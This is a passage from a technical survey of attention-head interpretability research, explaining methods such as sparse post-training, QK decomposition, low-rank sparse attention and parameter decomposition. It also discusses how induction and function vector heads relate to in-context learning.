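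Many heads can also share one edge. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of heads by training GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention between tokens. By the end, only 0.22 percent of the possible connections were active, while the loss had risen only from 3.48 to about 3.50. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads then accounted for 80 percent of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90 percent of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions.

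Draye and colleagues think their result for this prompt agrees with the French case, but the agreement is loose. In their model, the "opposite" features act mainly on the key, at the word "large", while in Haiku they act on the query. An earlier head could move the information to either place, so both accounts may be right for their own model. The sparse model is also a different network from the original GPT-2, so we can't infer from its five heads what the original's forty do.

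### Using the head's own directions

A trained dictionary always leaves an error term, and training one for every layer is expensive. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take their directions from the head's weights instead. A singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k p_k r_kᵀ

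x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (p_kᵀ x_i) (r_kᵀ x_j)

Here p_k is a direction in the destination vector, r_k is a direction in the source vector, and σ_k is a fixed strength. For a head in GPT-2 small, the sum has at most 64 terms, and each query direction interacts with exactly one key direction. Because the stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, each term splits further into what each component wrote along p_k or r_k, which Franco and colleagues call a signal.

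To find the signals that cause a given attention weight, they then rank the signals by their estimated effect on the weight and remove them one at a time, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. They recompute the softmax after every removal, so removing a signal that raises all scores equally doesn't change the weight. To handle rotary encoding, they rotate the stream vectors rather than the queries and keys, which lets them use one W_QK for all distances. The method needs only one run of the model.

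On the names task from the previous section, the resulting circuit for GPT-2 small had 154 edges on average, compared with 639 for a predecessor method that ignored softmax. For Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used a single direction. To interpret the signals, the researchers had a language model describe each one from texts where it was strong, then had a judge model test the description on other texts. By this test, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since a description passes if the judge accepts it reliably more often for texts where the signal is strong than for random texts.

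The method also shows that GPT-2 small does the names task in two ways, depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", and name mover 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, head 9.9 receives quite different signals, with vaguer descriptions about parallel structure. Averaging results over both orders would hide this difference. It is unclear how a "second item" signal fits with the position signal that Wang and colleagues found, which seemed to encode a distance. Franco and colleagues call the automatic descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. Their method also can't trace what caused an MLP layer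 to write a signal.

### Comparing matches with mismatches

A researcher who already suspects what a head matches on can test the idea more directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries together with two kinds of keys, those that match the query in the property of interest and those that don't, and keep everything else the same. They average the outer product q kᵀ over each group and subtract:

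ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matches − average of q kᵀ over mismatches

Suppose queries and keys have two dimensions. The first coordinate of the query is 1 or −1 at random, and the first coordinate of the key equals it in a match and is its negative in a mismatch. The second coordinates have the same average product, c, in both groups. The average outer product of query and key is then a diagonal matrix, with entries 1 and c for matches and −1 and c for mismatches. Subtracting the second matrix from the first gives ΔC. The c cancels, leaving a 2 in the top left corner as the only nonzero entry, so this property affects the score only through the first coordinate. In a real head, a singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the relevant directions for queries and keys and shows how many are needed to capture the property.

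Lee and colleagues first tried this on small trained heads whose inputs they had built from two hidden variables, so they knew the right answer. The method found the correct number of dimensions for each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When they swapped the relevant parts of two keys, all the attention moved from one position to the other. In heads that were too small, the two variables shared dimensions and the method could not separate them.

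They then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. For the Llama heads they selected, each of five categories needed only one direction. This may partly reflect the method. If the query hardly varies within a category, ΔC is close to the outer product of one fixed query vector and the difference between two average keys, which always has rank one. The intervention is better evidence. Swapping the five-dimensional part between a fruit and an animal moved much more attention from one to the other than swapping five random dimensions did. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use something else.

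A second experiment used texts that put nine objects in nine boxes and end with a question about which box contains one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the right box from the order of the objects or from the word "jam". Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and the word took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

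Once the directions are known, every attention score splits into a part due to order, a part due to the word and a remainder:

score = order part + word part + remainder

In Lee and colleagues' example, the word part is larger than the order part, though that could be because it has more dimensions. The order part also favours a wrong box, a mistake that one might miss in the attention weights. The remainder shows how much of the score the hypothesis fails to explain. But the method finds only what one looks for, whereas a feature dictionary can reveal pairs that nobody expected, such as those in the banana prompt.

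### Average and specific parts

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) splits the score in another way, as part of an attempt to prove bounds on how well a model performs. It computes the model's average activation at each position over a whole dataset. Every stream vector is then this average plus a part specific to the current text, and queries and keys split the same way. Multiplying out the score gives four terms. The table uses one-dimensional queries and keys. The query has an average of 2 and a specific part of 1. Both keys have an average of 1, and their specific parts are 0 for source 1 and 2 for source 2.

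| Query part | Key part | Source 1 | Source 2 | What the term captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 2 | 2 | Preference for certain positions in any text |
| Average | Specific | 0 | 4 | Sources that attract attention from anywhere |
| Specific | Average | 1 | 1 | An effect of this destination on all sources |
| Specific | Specific | 0 | 2 | A match between this destination and this source |
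| Total | | 3 | 9 | |

Source 2's score is higher by 6. Of that difference, 4 comes from source 2 attracting attention from any destination, and only 2 from its match with this particular destination. The third term adds the same amount to both sources, so softmax cancels it. In practice this term is usually close to equal across sources, but not exactly equal, because the average key can differ between positions. For the same reason, the first term can favour recent tokens, so the explanation may still have to include position.

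The distinction is useful for heads like the one in the multiple-choice case, which attends more to correct answers than to incorrect ones even when the model isn't about to answer. That part of its score belongs mostly in the second row, while the extra attention when the model is about to answer belongs in the fourth.

Computing the split requires only averages. To break down the fourth term further, the researchers used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. In their example, one pair of features interacts far more strongly than any other, which gives some hope that a short list of pairs could replace the full calculation. But the attention results are illustrations from individual texts, and the researchers did not measure how closely such a list would reproduce a head's attention.

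### Which half of a head is harder to read?

According to Kamath and colleagues, attribution graphs without the QK half are useless for many prompts, because why a head attended somewhere is often the crux of the computation. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, takes almost the opposite view, that the attention pattern is already legible and the OV half is opaque.

Oskin calls attention weights legible because one can plot them and see where a head attended, whereas the entries of a value vector have no fixed meaning. Kamath and colleagues use the word in a different sense, since they want to know why the weights came out as they did. A plot for the Sally prompt would show attention from "Aunt" to "Sally", and they set out to explain why it is there.

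Oskin's remedy for the OV half is to pass every entry of the value through a sigmoid, so that it lies between 0 and 1 and can stand for the degree to which some property holds at the source. The head then writes

W_O Σ_j A_ij σ(W_V x_j)

W_O stays unrestricted. When Oskin tied the output to the vocabulary instead, the values collapsed to constants. The sigmoid prevents W_O and W_V from merging into one OV matrix, but the values still don't depend on the destination, so the limits on direction and sign remain. Penalties during training push the entries towards 0 or towards the nearer end of the range. A second version builds its values from pairs of such entries, as "A and B" or "A and not B".

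Oskin trained models with 125 million parameters in five designs that differed in the version used and in how many heads used it. With only the penalty towards 0, between 44 and 62 percent of value entries counted as selective, meaning they varied between tokens and were within 0.1 of 0 or 1 more than half of the time. One entry, for example, was highest on "body", "mind", "love" and "idea". An entry can meet this criterion without having a clear meaning, and only about half of the selective entries had one. Performance was mostly close to that of an ordinary model, but when all heads used the simpler version with the penalty towards 0, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 25.4 to 21.4 percent. Each result comes from a single training run.

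A feature dictionary can show that an ordinary head's OV circuit is simpler than its QK circuit. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Haiku that helps with rhymes. It attends from "gleam", at the end of a line, to the line break after "dream". The feature pair that contributes most to the attention score combines a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after that sound. The OV circuit just copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

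Attention patterns are also less readable than Oskin assumes, at least in the middle layers. Another head in Haiku tends to connect places that don't belong together. It was tested on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. Yet in an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, this head puts 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The attention plot doesn't explain why. Splitting the score into features revealed an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query and a "Zambian" feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written "Zambian" features at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention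 to "a" fell to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27.

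## Is a single head the right unit to study?

Several results so far involved groups of heads. Six heads in GELU-4L together erase another head's output, and researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to stop it from copying "Sally". Other heads seem to have more than one function. Haiku's multiple-choice head, for example, is most active on texts that contain no multiple-choice questions.

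### Why heads and behaviours need not match

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and later layers receive only the sum. Suppose a behaviour consists of reading a direction a at the source and writing a direction b at the destination, both of length one. The layer as a whole does this with strength

Σ_h A^h_ij (bᵀ W_OV^h a)

One head with an attention weight of 0.8 and a bracket of 1 gives a strength of 0.8. Two heads that each have an attention weight of 0.8 and a bracket of 0.5 give the same total, so the predictions are the same and training does not directly favor the single head. Sharing can even help, because a head in GPT-2 small passes on at most 64 numbers, while two heads that attend to the same token can pass on up to 128. Two heads can also implement rules that neither could alone, as in the toy task with token 0.

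A single head can do several jobs because W_QK can give high scores to many different combinations of destination and source, and W_OV can handle up to 64 independent directions. If two behaviours rarely occur in the same text, they hardly interfere with each other. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also complete acronyms and copy tokens. They also cite a survey of GPT-2's heads in which researchers failed to interpret more than 90 percent of them.

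Researchers often call all of this attention head superposition. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use the term only when a layer spreads several behaviours over a smaller number of heads. By that definition, two heads that share one behaviour are not an example.

### Anthropic's six questions

In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for units of attention that need not match individual heads. Each unit combines a rule for where to attend with the information to move. They split the problem into six questions and asked readers to treat their answers as preliminary.

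| Question | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Do heads in the same layer share units? | Yes |
| Does where a unit attends go together with what it moves? | Probably |
| How many dimensions does a unit move? | Anything from one to many, with no separate groups |
| How many dimensions does its query-key match need? | Open, but one may be too few |
| Do different layers share units? | Yes, in the two layers they tested |
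| Why does attention go where it does? | Open |

The evidence on sharing within a layer comes from multitoken transcoders. A multitoken transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an attention layer's output from a large dictionary of features. It computes each feature's strength a_f at the source, moves it with a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes it along a direction d_f at the destination:

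output_i = Σ_f d_f Σ_j (Σ_h m_fh A^h_ij) a_f(x_j)

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. The number m_fh is how much feature f uses head h, and it is the same for every text. They also trained versions in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, these single-head versions usually needed two to four times as many active features, and their features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. A restricted transcoder should do worse than an unrestricted one in any case, so the size of the gap is the evidence on whether a single head is the right unit.

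The mixtures can contain negative amounts. Many features add information from the current token and subtract information from the previous one, which no single softmax head can do. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what this is for.

To test whether layers share units, they trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contain the model's clearest induction heads. A single autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error. They regard this as significant evidence that layers share units. But information that stays in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10 can enter the value vectors of both, so a single autoencoder could need fewer active features even if each layer used them differently.

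### Diagonalising the query-key product

None of these results explains why a head attends where it does, because the transcoders take over the original attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues' proposal for this is QK diagonalisation. One encoder turns the query into a list of feature strengths, another does the same for the key, and the score counts only pairs with the same number:

score_ij ≈ Σ_k α_k(q_i) β_k(k_j)

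With 100 active features on each side, this leaves at most 100 terms instead of 10,000, and one can read each as a single condition, such as "the query needs a surname and the key offers one".

The hard part is using few terms. A singular value decomposition already writes a 64-dimensional head's scores exactly as 64 products of this kind, so a learned dictionary is worthwhile only if far fewer than 64 are active at a time. Jermyn and colleagues found no version with one-dimensional features that used so few and also matched the attention patterns well. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the scores, however many others were available. Some were subtler than ordinary induction, such as features that matched surnames, or syllables in words that begin with C or K. The researchers suspected that one dimension per feature is too few, and moved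 on to features with several dimensions.

### Splitting weights into removable parts

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, split up the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a small remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c p_cᵀ + Δ

A part reads one number from its input, p_cᵀx, and writes it along u_c. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network estimates how much the model needs each part at each position of a text, as a number g_c between 0 (not needed) and 1 (needed). The method then replaces the matrix with a version in which the parts have been scaled down:

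W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c p_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

The remainder always counts as unneeded, so the method can keep, shrink or remove it. Training makes the g_c as small as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same for every permitted choice of the m_c. There are too many choices to test them all, so training uses random ones together with ones that an adversary optimises to change the output the most. Another penalty discourages parts that the model needs on many inputs, because such a part may combine several unrelated mechanisms.

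The requirement to allow any combination of removals matters because parts can cancel. Suppose one part raises the logit of "her" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both could be counted as unneeded if the test only removed all such parts at once. Removing just one changes the logit by 3, so VPD has to count both as needed. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that is a lookup table, with a separate made-up part for every training text, because leaving in the parts made for other texts would disturb the model's output on the current one.

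Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each position. When the researchers varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders for the MLP layers, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This suggests that VPD finds structure that is in the weights, since it doesn't keep splitting them into finer parts when more parts are available.

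The decomposition is still approximate. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and keeping only the parts with g_c above zero raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original reached after about 12 percent of its training compute. An adversary that takes 20 optimisation steps changes the predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but with 160 steps the divergence rises to 25, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit noise in circuits that are otherwise idle, but they think much more robustness than this is achievable.

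One of their examples shows the adversary's effect. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers searched without an adversary for the smallest set of parts that predicts "her", they found six, which together give it a probability of 0.895. That probability falls below 0.0005 when an adversary chooses how much of the other parts to leave in. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts. This suggests that the model uses many more parts to predict "her" than the six that are enough to produce it.

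### One previous-token rule in several heads

VPD can find behaviours that cross head boundaries because it splits the query matrices of all six heads together. A query part reads one direction p_c from the stream and writes a different vector u_c^h into each head's query. A key part likewise reads r_d and writes w_d^h. The attention score in head h then splits into one term for each pair of a query part and a key part:

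score^h_ij = Σ_c Σ_d (p_cᵀ x_i) (u_c^hᵀ R_τ w_d^h) (r_dᵀ x_j)

Here τ is the distance between the two positions and R_τ is the rotation that rotary encoding applies for that distance. The formula leaves out the remainders Δ. Each term in the sum is the pair's data-dependent interaction strength, the amount the pair adds to the score between two particular tokens.

The static interaction strength leaves out the text as far as possible:

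static strength = ± ‖p_c‖ ‖r_d‖ (u_c^hᵀ R_τ w_d^h)

The lengths of p_c and r_d put all pairs on the same scale. The sign does come from data, because multiplying p_c and u_c by −1 leaves the part unchanged but reverses the sign of the bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues use the signs that p_cᵀx and r_dᵀx have on average where the model depends on the parts. They then standardise the strengths within each head, since softmax acts on each head separately.

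Suppose p_cᵀ x_i is 4 and r_dᵀ x_j is 3 for every token, and the pair supplies the whole score. With invented numbers for two heads:

| | Bracket at distance 1 | Bracket at distance 10 | Score at distance 1 | Score at distance 10 | Ratio of attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 1.2 | 122 |
| Head B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.6 | 11 |

The same pair makes both heads prefer recent tokens, and it does so more strongly in head A.

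Bushnaq and colleagues found such a pair in layer 1, the model's second layer. Head 1 in that layer looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60 percent of its attention on the token before. Query part 316 and key part 329 have their largest weights in this head but also substantial weights in others. In several heads, their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. The model needs the query part on 96.7 percent of tokens and the key part on 99.8 percent. This nearly constant activity fits Fittschen and colleagues' finding that previous-token heads in another model build their queries and keys from a vector that is almost the same at every position.

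Two interventions support this. Ablating query part 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query part made no visible difference. Because part 316 also interacts with other key parts, the second intervention removed only its interaction with key part 329 from the scores. This eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly. Both interventions measured attention, not predictions. The parts are linked to predictions through their training, which required the output to stay nearly the same when unneeded parts were removed.

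The researchers then asked whether these heads all move the same information. They compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and write to, leaving out head 4, which hardly takes part. By chance, two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream overlap by about a sixth. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as chance predicts or slightly less, and the write subspaces about as much or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak. They tentatively suggest that the heads share a rule for where to attend but mostly move different information, perhaps because together they can read more of the previous token than one head could. If so, it is partly a matter of definition whether this is one behaviour in several heads or several behaviours that share a rule for where to attend.

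Head 1 has a second function. Query part 316 interacts with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pair draws attention to the boundaries between phrases. Heads 0 and 5 use this pair to attend to boundaries a few tokens back, head 4 uses it to attend to boundaries much further back, and head 1 uses it mainly to increase a boundary token's attention to itself.

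Another behaviour comes closer to belonging to one head. Query part 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and interacts with key parts for "it" and "there", almost entirely in head 3 and to a lesser extent in head 5. The rule is crude, so a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Query part 308 also responds to the verb in "he was", but it usually has no effect there because no matching key is present. So even a part with a clear meaning has an effect only in combination with another.

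### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one made of simpler heads. They found some interpretable heads but could not get the training to work well. He and colleagues had more success with a similar design, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). Each Lorsa unit reads one direction v and writes one direction o:

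z_i = Σ_j A_ij (vᵀ x_j), and the unit writes z_i o

At each position, only the units with the largest z are active. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 units active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, with 128 active. Training makes the units' total output match that of the original layer.

Many of the units look like narrow versions of known heads. One does induction only for the word "you", and its output comes in almost equal parts from two of Pythia's induction heads, 5.0 and 5.7. In Llama, the prompt "36+62=" activates three units that read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, a combination that only 36 satisfies.

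For each unit in Pythia, He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90 percent of the unit's output. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. In their main text, they report that only about 25 percent of units are spread over several heads, which does not agree with this breakdown. By this count, about half of the units can each be studied in a single head, even if that head also contains many others.

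Lorsa units are only partly independent of one another. In Pythia, every 64 units share one set of queries and keys, so each group is almost an ordinary head with its OV matrix split into 64 parts. He and colleagues share them to save parameters, because they could not reduce the dimension of the queries and keys below that of the original heads without a severe loss of accuracy. Jermyn and colleagues had similar difficulties with one-dimensional matches. In one test, units with newly learned queries and keys left 11.3 percent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, and units that kept the original heads' queries and keys left 12.4 percent. The original attention patterns therefore worked nearly as well as the new ones. This small gap need not conflict with the factor of two to four in Anthropic's experiment, which compares the number of active features at equal error.

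Most Lorsa units end up never activating. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) treats the low dimensionality of attention outputs as a general challenge for sparse dictionaries. It starts each unit inside the subspace that one original head uses, which could bias the result towards units that belong to single heads.

The substitute model behind a standard attribution graph replaces only the MLP layers, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. OpenMOSS at Fudan University, the group behind Lorsa, has since built Complete Replacement Models, which also replace the attention layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, with separate nodes for attention. Replacing more of the model leaves more room for error. In one test, even a substitute that replaced just the MLP layers matched the original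 model's top prediction on only about half of the prompts.

Lorsa works on a model with 8 billion parameters, but it replaces the attention layer and has to match only that layer's output, so it may compute the output differently. VPD splits the model's own weights into parts that add up to the original, but so far VPD has worked only on a model less than a hundredth the size of Lorsa's.

Retraining a model can also make its heads better units of study. Draye and colleagues trained a sparse version of GPT-2 in which explaining 90 percent of a connection between features took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. The loss barely changed, so much of the sharing of work among GPT-2's heads seems unnecessary for its predictions.

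### An attention pattern can be nearly random

All these methods look for a better unit than the head, but Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, warn against explaining a model from any unit in isolation. They study strings of balanced brackets of several types, in which "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. The obvious solution is to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had seen trained heads do so.

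Wen and colleagues prove that it is only one solution among many. They consider two-layer models whose first layer outputs each bracket's type and depth. In the second layer, normalisation directly after attention removes the overall size of the result, so the softmax denominator doesn't matter. For the model to predict optimally at every length, each matching pair of brackets has to cancel:

exp(score_i,open) W_OV x_open + exp(score_i,close) W_OV x_close = 0

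The contributions of a matched pair of brackets must cancel. Otherwise, inserting the same pair repeatedly would eventually outweigh the unmatched bracket, even though the correct prediction had not changed. Under mild conditions, and with a suitable MLP layer afterwards, this balance is also sufficient for correct prediction.

If the opening and closing brackets yield v and −v, they need equal attention scores to cancel. If the closing bracket yields −2v, the opening bracket's score must be ln 2 higher. Cancellation restricts the scores only within each pair, so attention can differ greatly between pairs. It can even be uniform, in which case a plot of the attention pattern would show nothing about brackets. In "( [ ]", uniform attention adds up a for the round bracket, b for the opening square bracket and −b for the closing one. The square brackets cancel, leaving a, which the MLP layer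 can use to detect that a round bracket is still open.

Trained models vary almost as much as the theorem allows. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all of them reached at least 97 percent accuracy. The average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on a test string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to a simple form, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variation depends heavily on the architecture.

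A clear attention pattern can also mislead. A one-layer model trained to copy its input attended only to closing brackets, yet it was more than 90 percent accurate because the residual stream carries each token forward without attention. Studying a single weight matrix can mislead too. Wen and colleagues prove that one can prune a large random transformer into two models that behave differently but are identical in any one chosen matrix.

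The results of removing heads depend on the method. Wen and colleagues compare two earlier studies. In one, researchers disabled one head at a time and left the rest unchanged, and the most important heads were usually not interpretable. In the other, researchers retrained the model with a penalty on the number of heads, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable roles. But retraining changes the remaining heads, so they may not have had these roles before.

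The theorems show that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, but they don't rule out finding which one a particular model uses. Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict work on whole circuits. An attention plot is not enough on its own to show what a component does, and neither are the eigenvalues of one OV matrix or the size of a part's weights in each head. Showing function takes evidence that connects a component to the output of the same model. Path patching in GPT-2 small provides this by measuring how the correct name's lead changes when one path changes. The hand-built induction circuit, which copied tokens before any training, also provides it.

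Evidence from weights remains valid when it covers the matrices that act together. The balance condition combines W_QK with W_OV, and it predicts accuracy on longer strings, which attention patterns alone do not. When Wen and colleagues added a training penalty that made their models more balanced, the models became more accurate on strings about 16 times as long as those they had trained on.

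## What does a circuit show about what a model can do?

Wen and colleagues' balance condition predicts how well a model will do on strings longer than any it was trained on. Most findings about circuits support narrower conclusions. They may show that a mechanism is possible, that a model contains it, or that the model uses it on certain texts, but not that the model has a general ability.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

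Take the ability to continue a repeated sequence. "Transformers can do this by induction" could mean any of the following:

| Claim | For induction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture can express the computation | Some two-layer transformer copies what followed the current token last time | A proof or a hand-built model |
| The trained weights contain it | This model has a previous-token head and an induction head that fit together | Analysis of the matrices that act together |
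| The model uses it on given inputs | Ablating these heads makes predictions on this text worse | Interventions on those inputs |
| The ability holds on new inputs | The model continues sequences unlike any in its training | Tests of the whole model on such inputs |

If no transformer of a certain size can solve a task, no trained model of that size will solve it. Sanford and colleagues proved a result of this kind for one-layer models. A proof that some transformer can solve a task shows much less about trained models, because training may never find the necessary weights. Dong and colleagues' theorem about random queries and keys has this limitation. A model can also pass every test on new inputs without anyone knowing which circuit it uses.

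Weights can even contain half of a computation. One example is a small transformer with six layers of four heads, trained on Nietzsche's writings one character at a time. When a certain head in its last layer attends to an opening bracket, the head's OV circuit raises the logit of the closing bracket. This is what a bracket-closing head would need to write. But the head's QK circuit doesn't distinguish brackets that are still open from those that already have a partner. In "A (B (C) D", the first bracket is the open one, and the head attends more to the second. On other text it behaves like an induction head. Anyone who looked only at the OV circuit would have credited this head with a skill it lacks. (The evidence is a handful of sentences and one head, so the rest of the model might still close brackets correctly.)

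### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

In the best-known argument from a circuit to an ability, Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They define in-context learning as predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones, and measure it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In nearly all their models with more than one layer, the difference ends up at about 0.4, so the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average.

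"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes a looser form of induction for large models, in which a head finds an earlier token similar to the current one and predicts something similar to what followed it. The paper offers six arguments based on 34 models and gives its own rating of each. The table shows these ratings for the claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, with a dash where the paper gives none.

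| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An architecture that makes induction easier shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | – |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility only |
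| The mechanism found in the weights should help with later tokens | Weak | – | – |
| Large models look like small ones on every measure | – | – | Analogy only |

The first argument is that induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same window in which the in-context learning score jumps from below 0.15 to about 0.4. The change is large enough to leave a visible bump in the training loss. But other heads that depend on composition might form at the same time, and large models have more room for them. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative explanation.

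The ablations are much better evidence. In small attention-only models, they showed that almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. There are no ablations of the full-scale models, which have up to 13 billion parameters, because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than the model. For large models, the evidence is therefore limited to correlation, examples and analogy. One example is a head in the 13-billion-parameter model, tested on text where each line has two words and a number that labels their pattern. From "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. About 65 percent of its attention went to lines with the right pattern. Such a head makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it can't show how much of a model's in-context learning comes from induction.

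The score is also an odd measure of ability. Ablating most of the other heads raised it, apparently because the damaged model could still copy tokens that it could no longer predict in other ways. A two-layer model scores about the same as one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, which the score does not include.

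### Learning a task from examples

More often, "in-context learning" means doing a new task after a few examples in the prompt, which is also what the commenter in the exchange with Byrnes meant. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tests whether induction heads are responsible for this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate.

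To find function vector heads for a task such as giving opposites, researchers first average each head's output over prompts with correct examples ("hot: cold, big: small"). They then shuffle the answers, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with its average. A head scores highly if this makes the right answer much more likely. Adding the average outputs of the top 2 percent of heads to the residual stream restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, though not in Pythia-2.8B.

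Few heads are in the top 2 percent for both function vectors and induction. In seven of the models there is no overlap, and in the others it is 5 to 15 percent. But function vector heads still score high on induction, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so ablating the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry information about the task. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind of head while keeping any that were in the top 2 percent for the other kind.

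In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy on the few-shot tasks about as much as ablating random heads did, while ablating function vector heads lowered it substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap widened with model size. On Olsson and colleagues' score, however, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, though this gap narrowed in larger models.

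The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads only for where they attend on repeated random tokens, not for what they write. They tested the heads on different tasks from the ones used to choose them, so a head can't look important merely because it was selected on the same task. But heads that affect one set of few-shot tasks will tend to affect another. Self-repair could also hide part of what the induction heads do.

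The evidence is now against the claim that induction heads are the main source of few-shot learning in larger models. This is compatible with what Olsson and colleagues measured, because models use induction heads to predict repeated text, but learning a task from examples is a different ability.

Induction may still help a model acquire few-shot ability during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy begins to rise when the induction heads appear and keeps rising after they have formed. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function vector head into an induction head. They suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. These heads may instead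 do both jobs, with induction scores that fall as their attention becomes more varied. Removing induction heads during training could test the first idea, but Yin and Steinhardt leave that to future work.

### Finding the rule, then the fact

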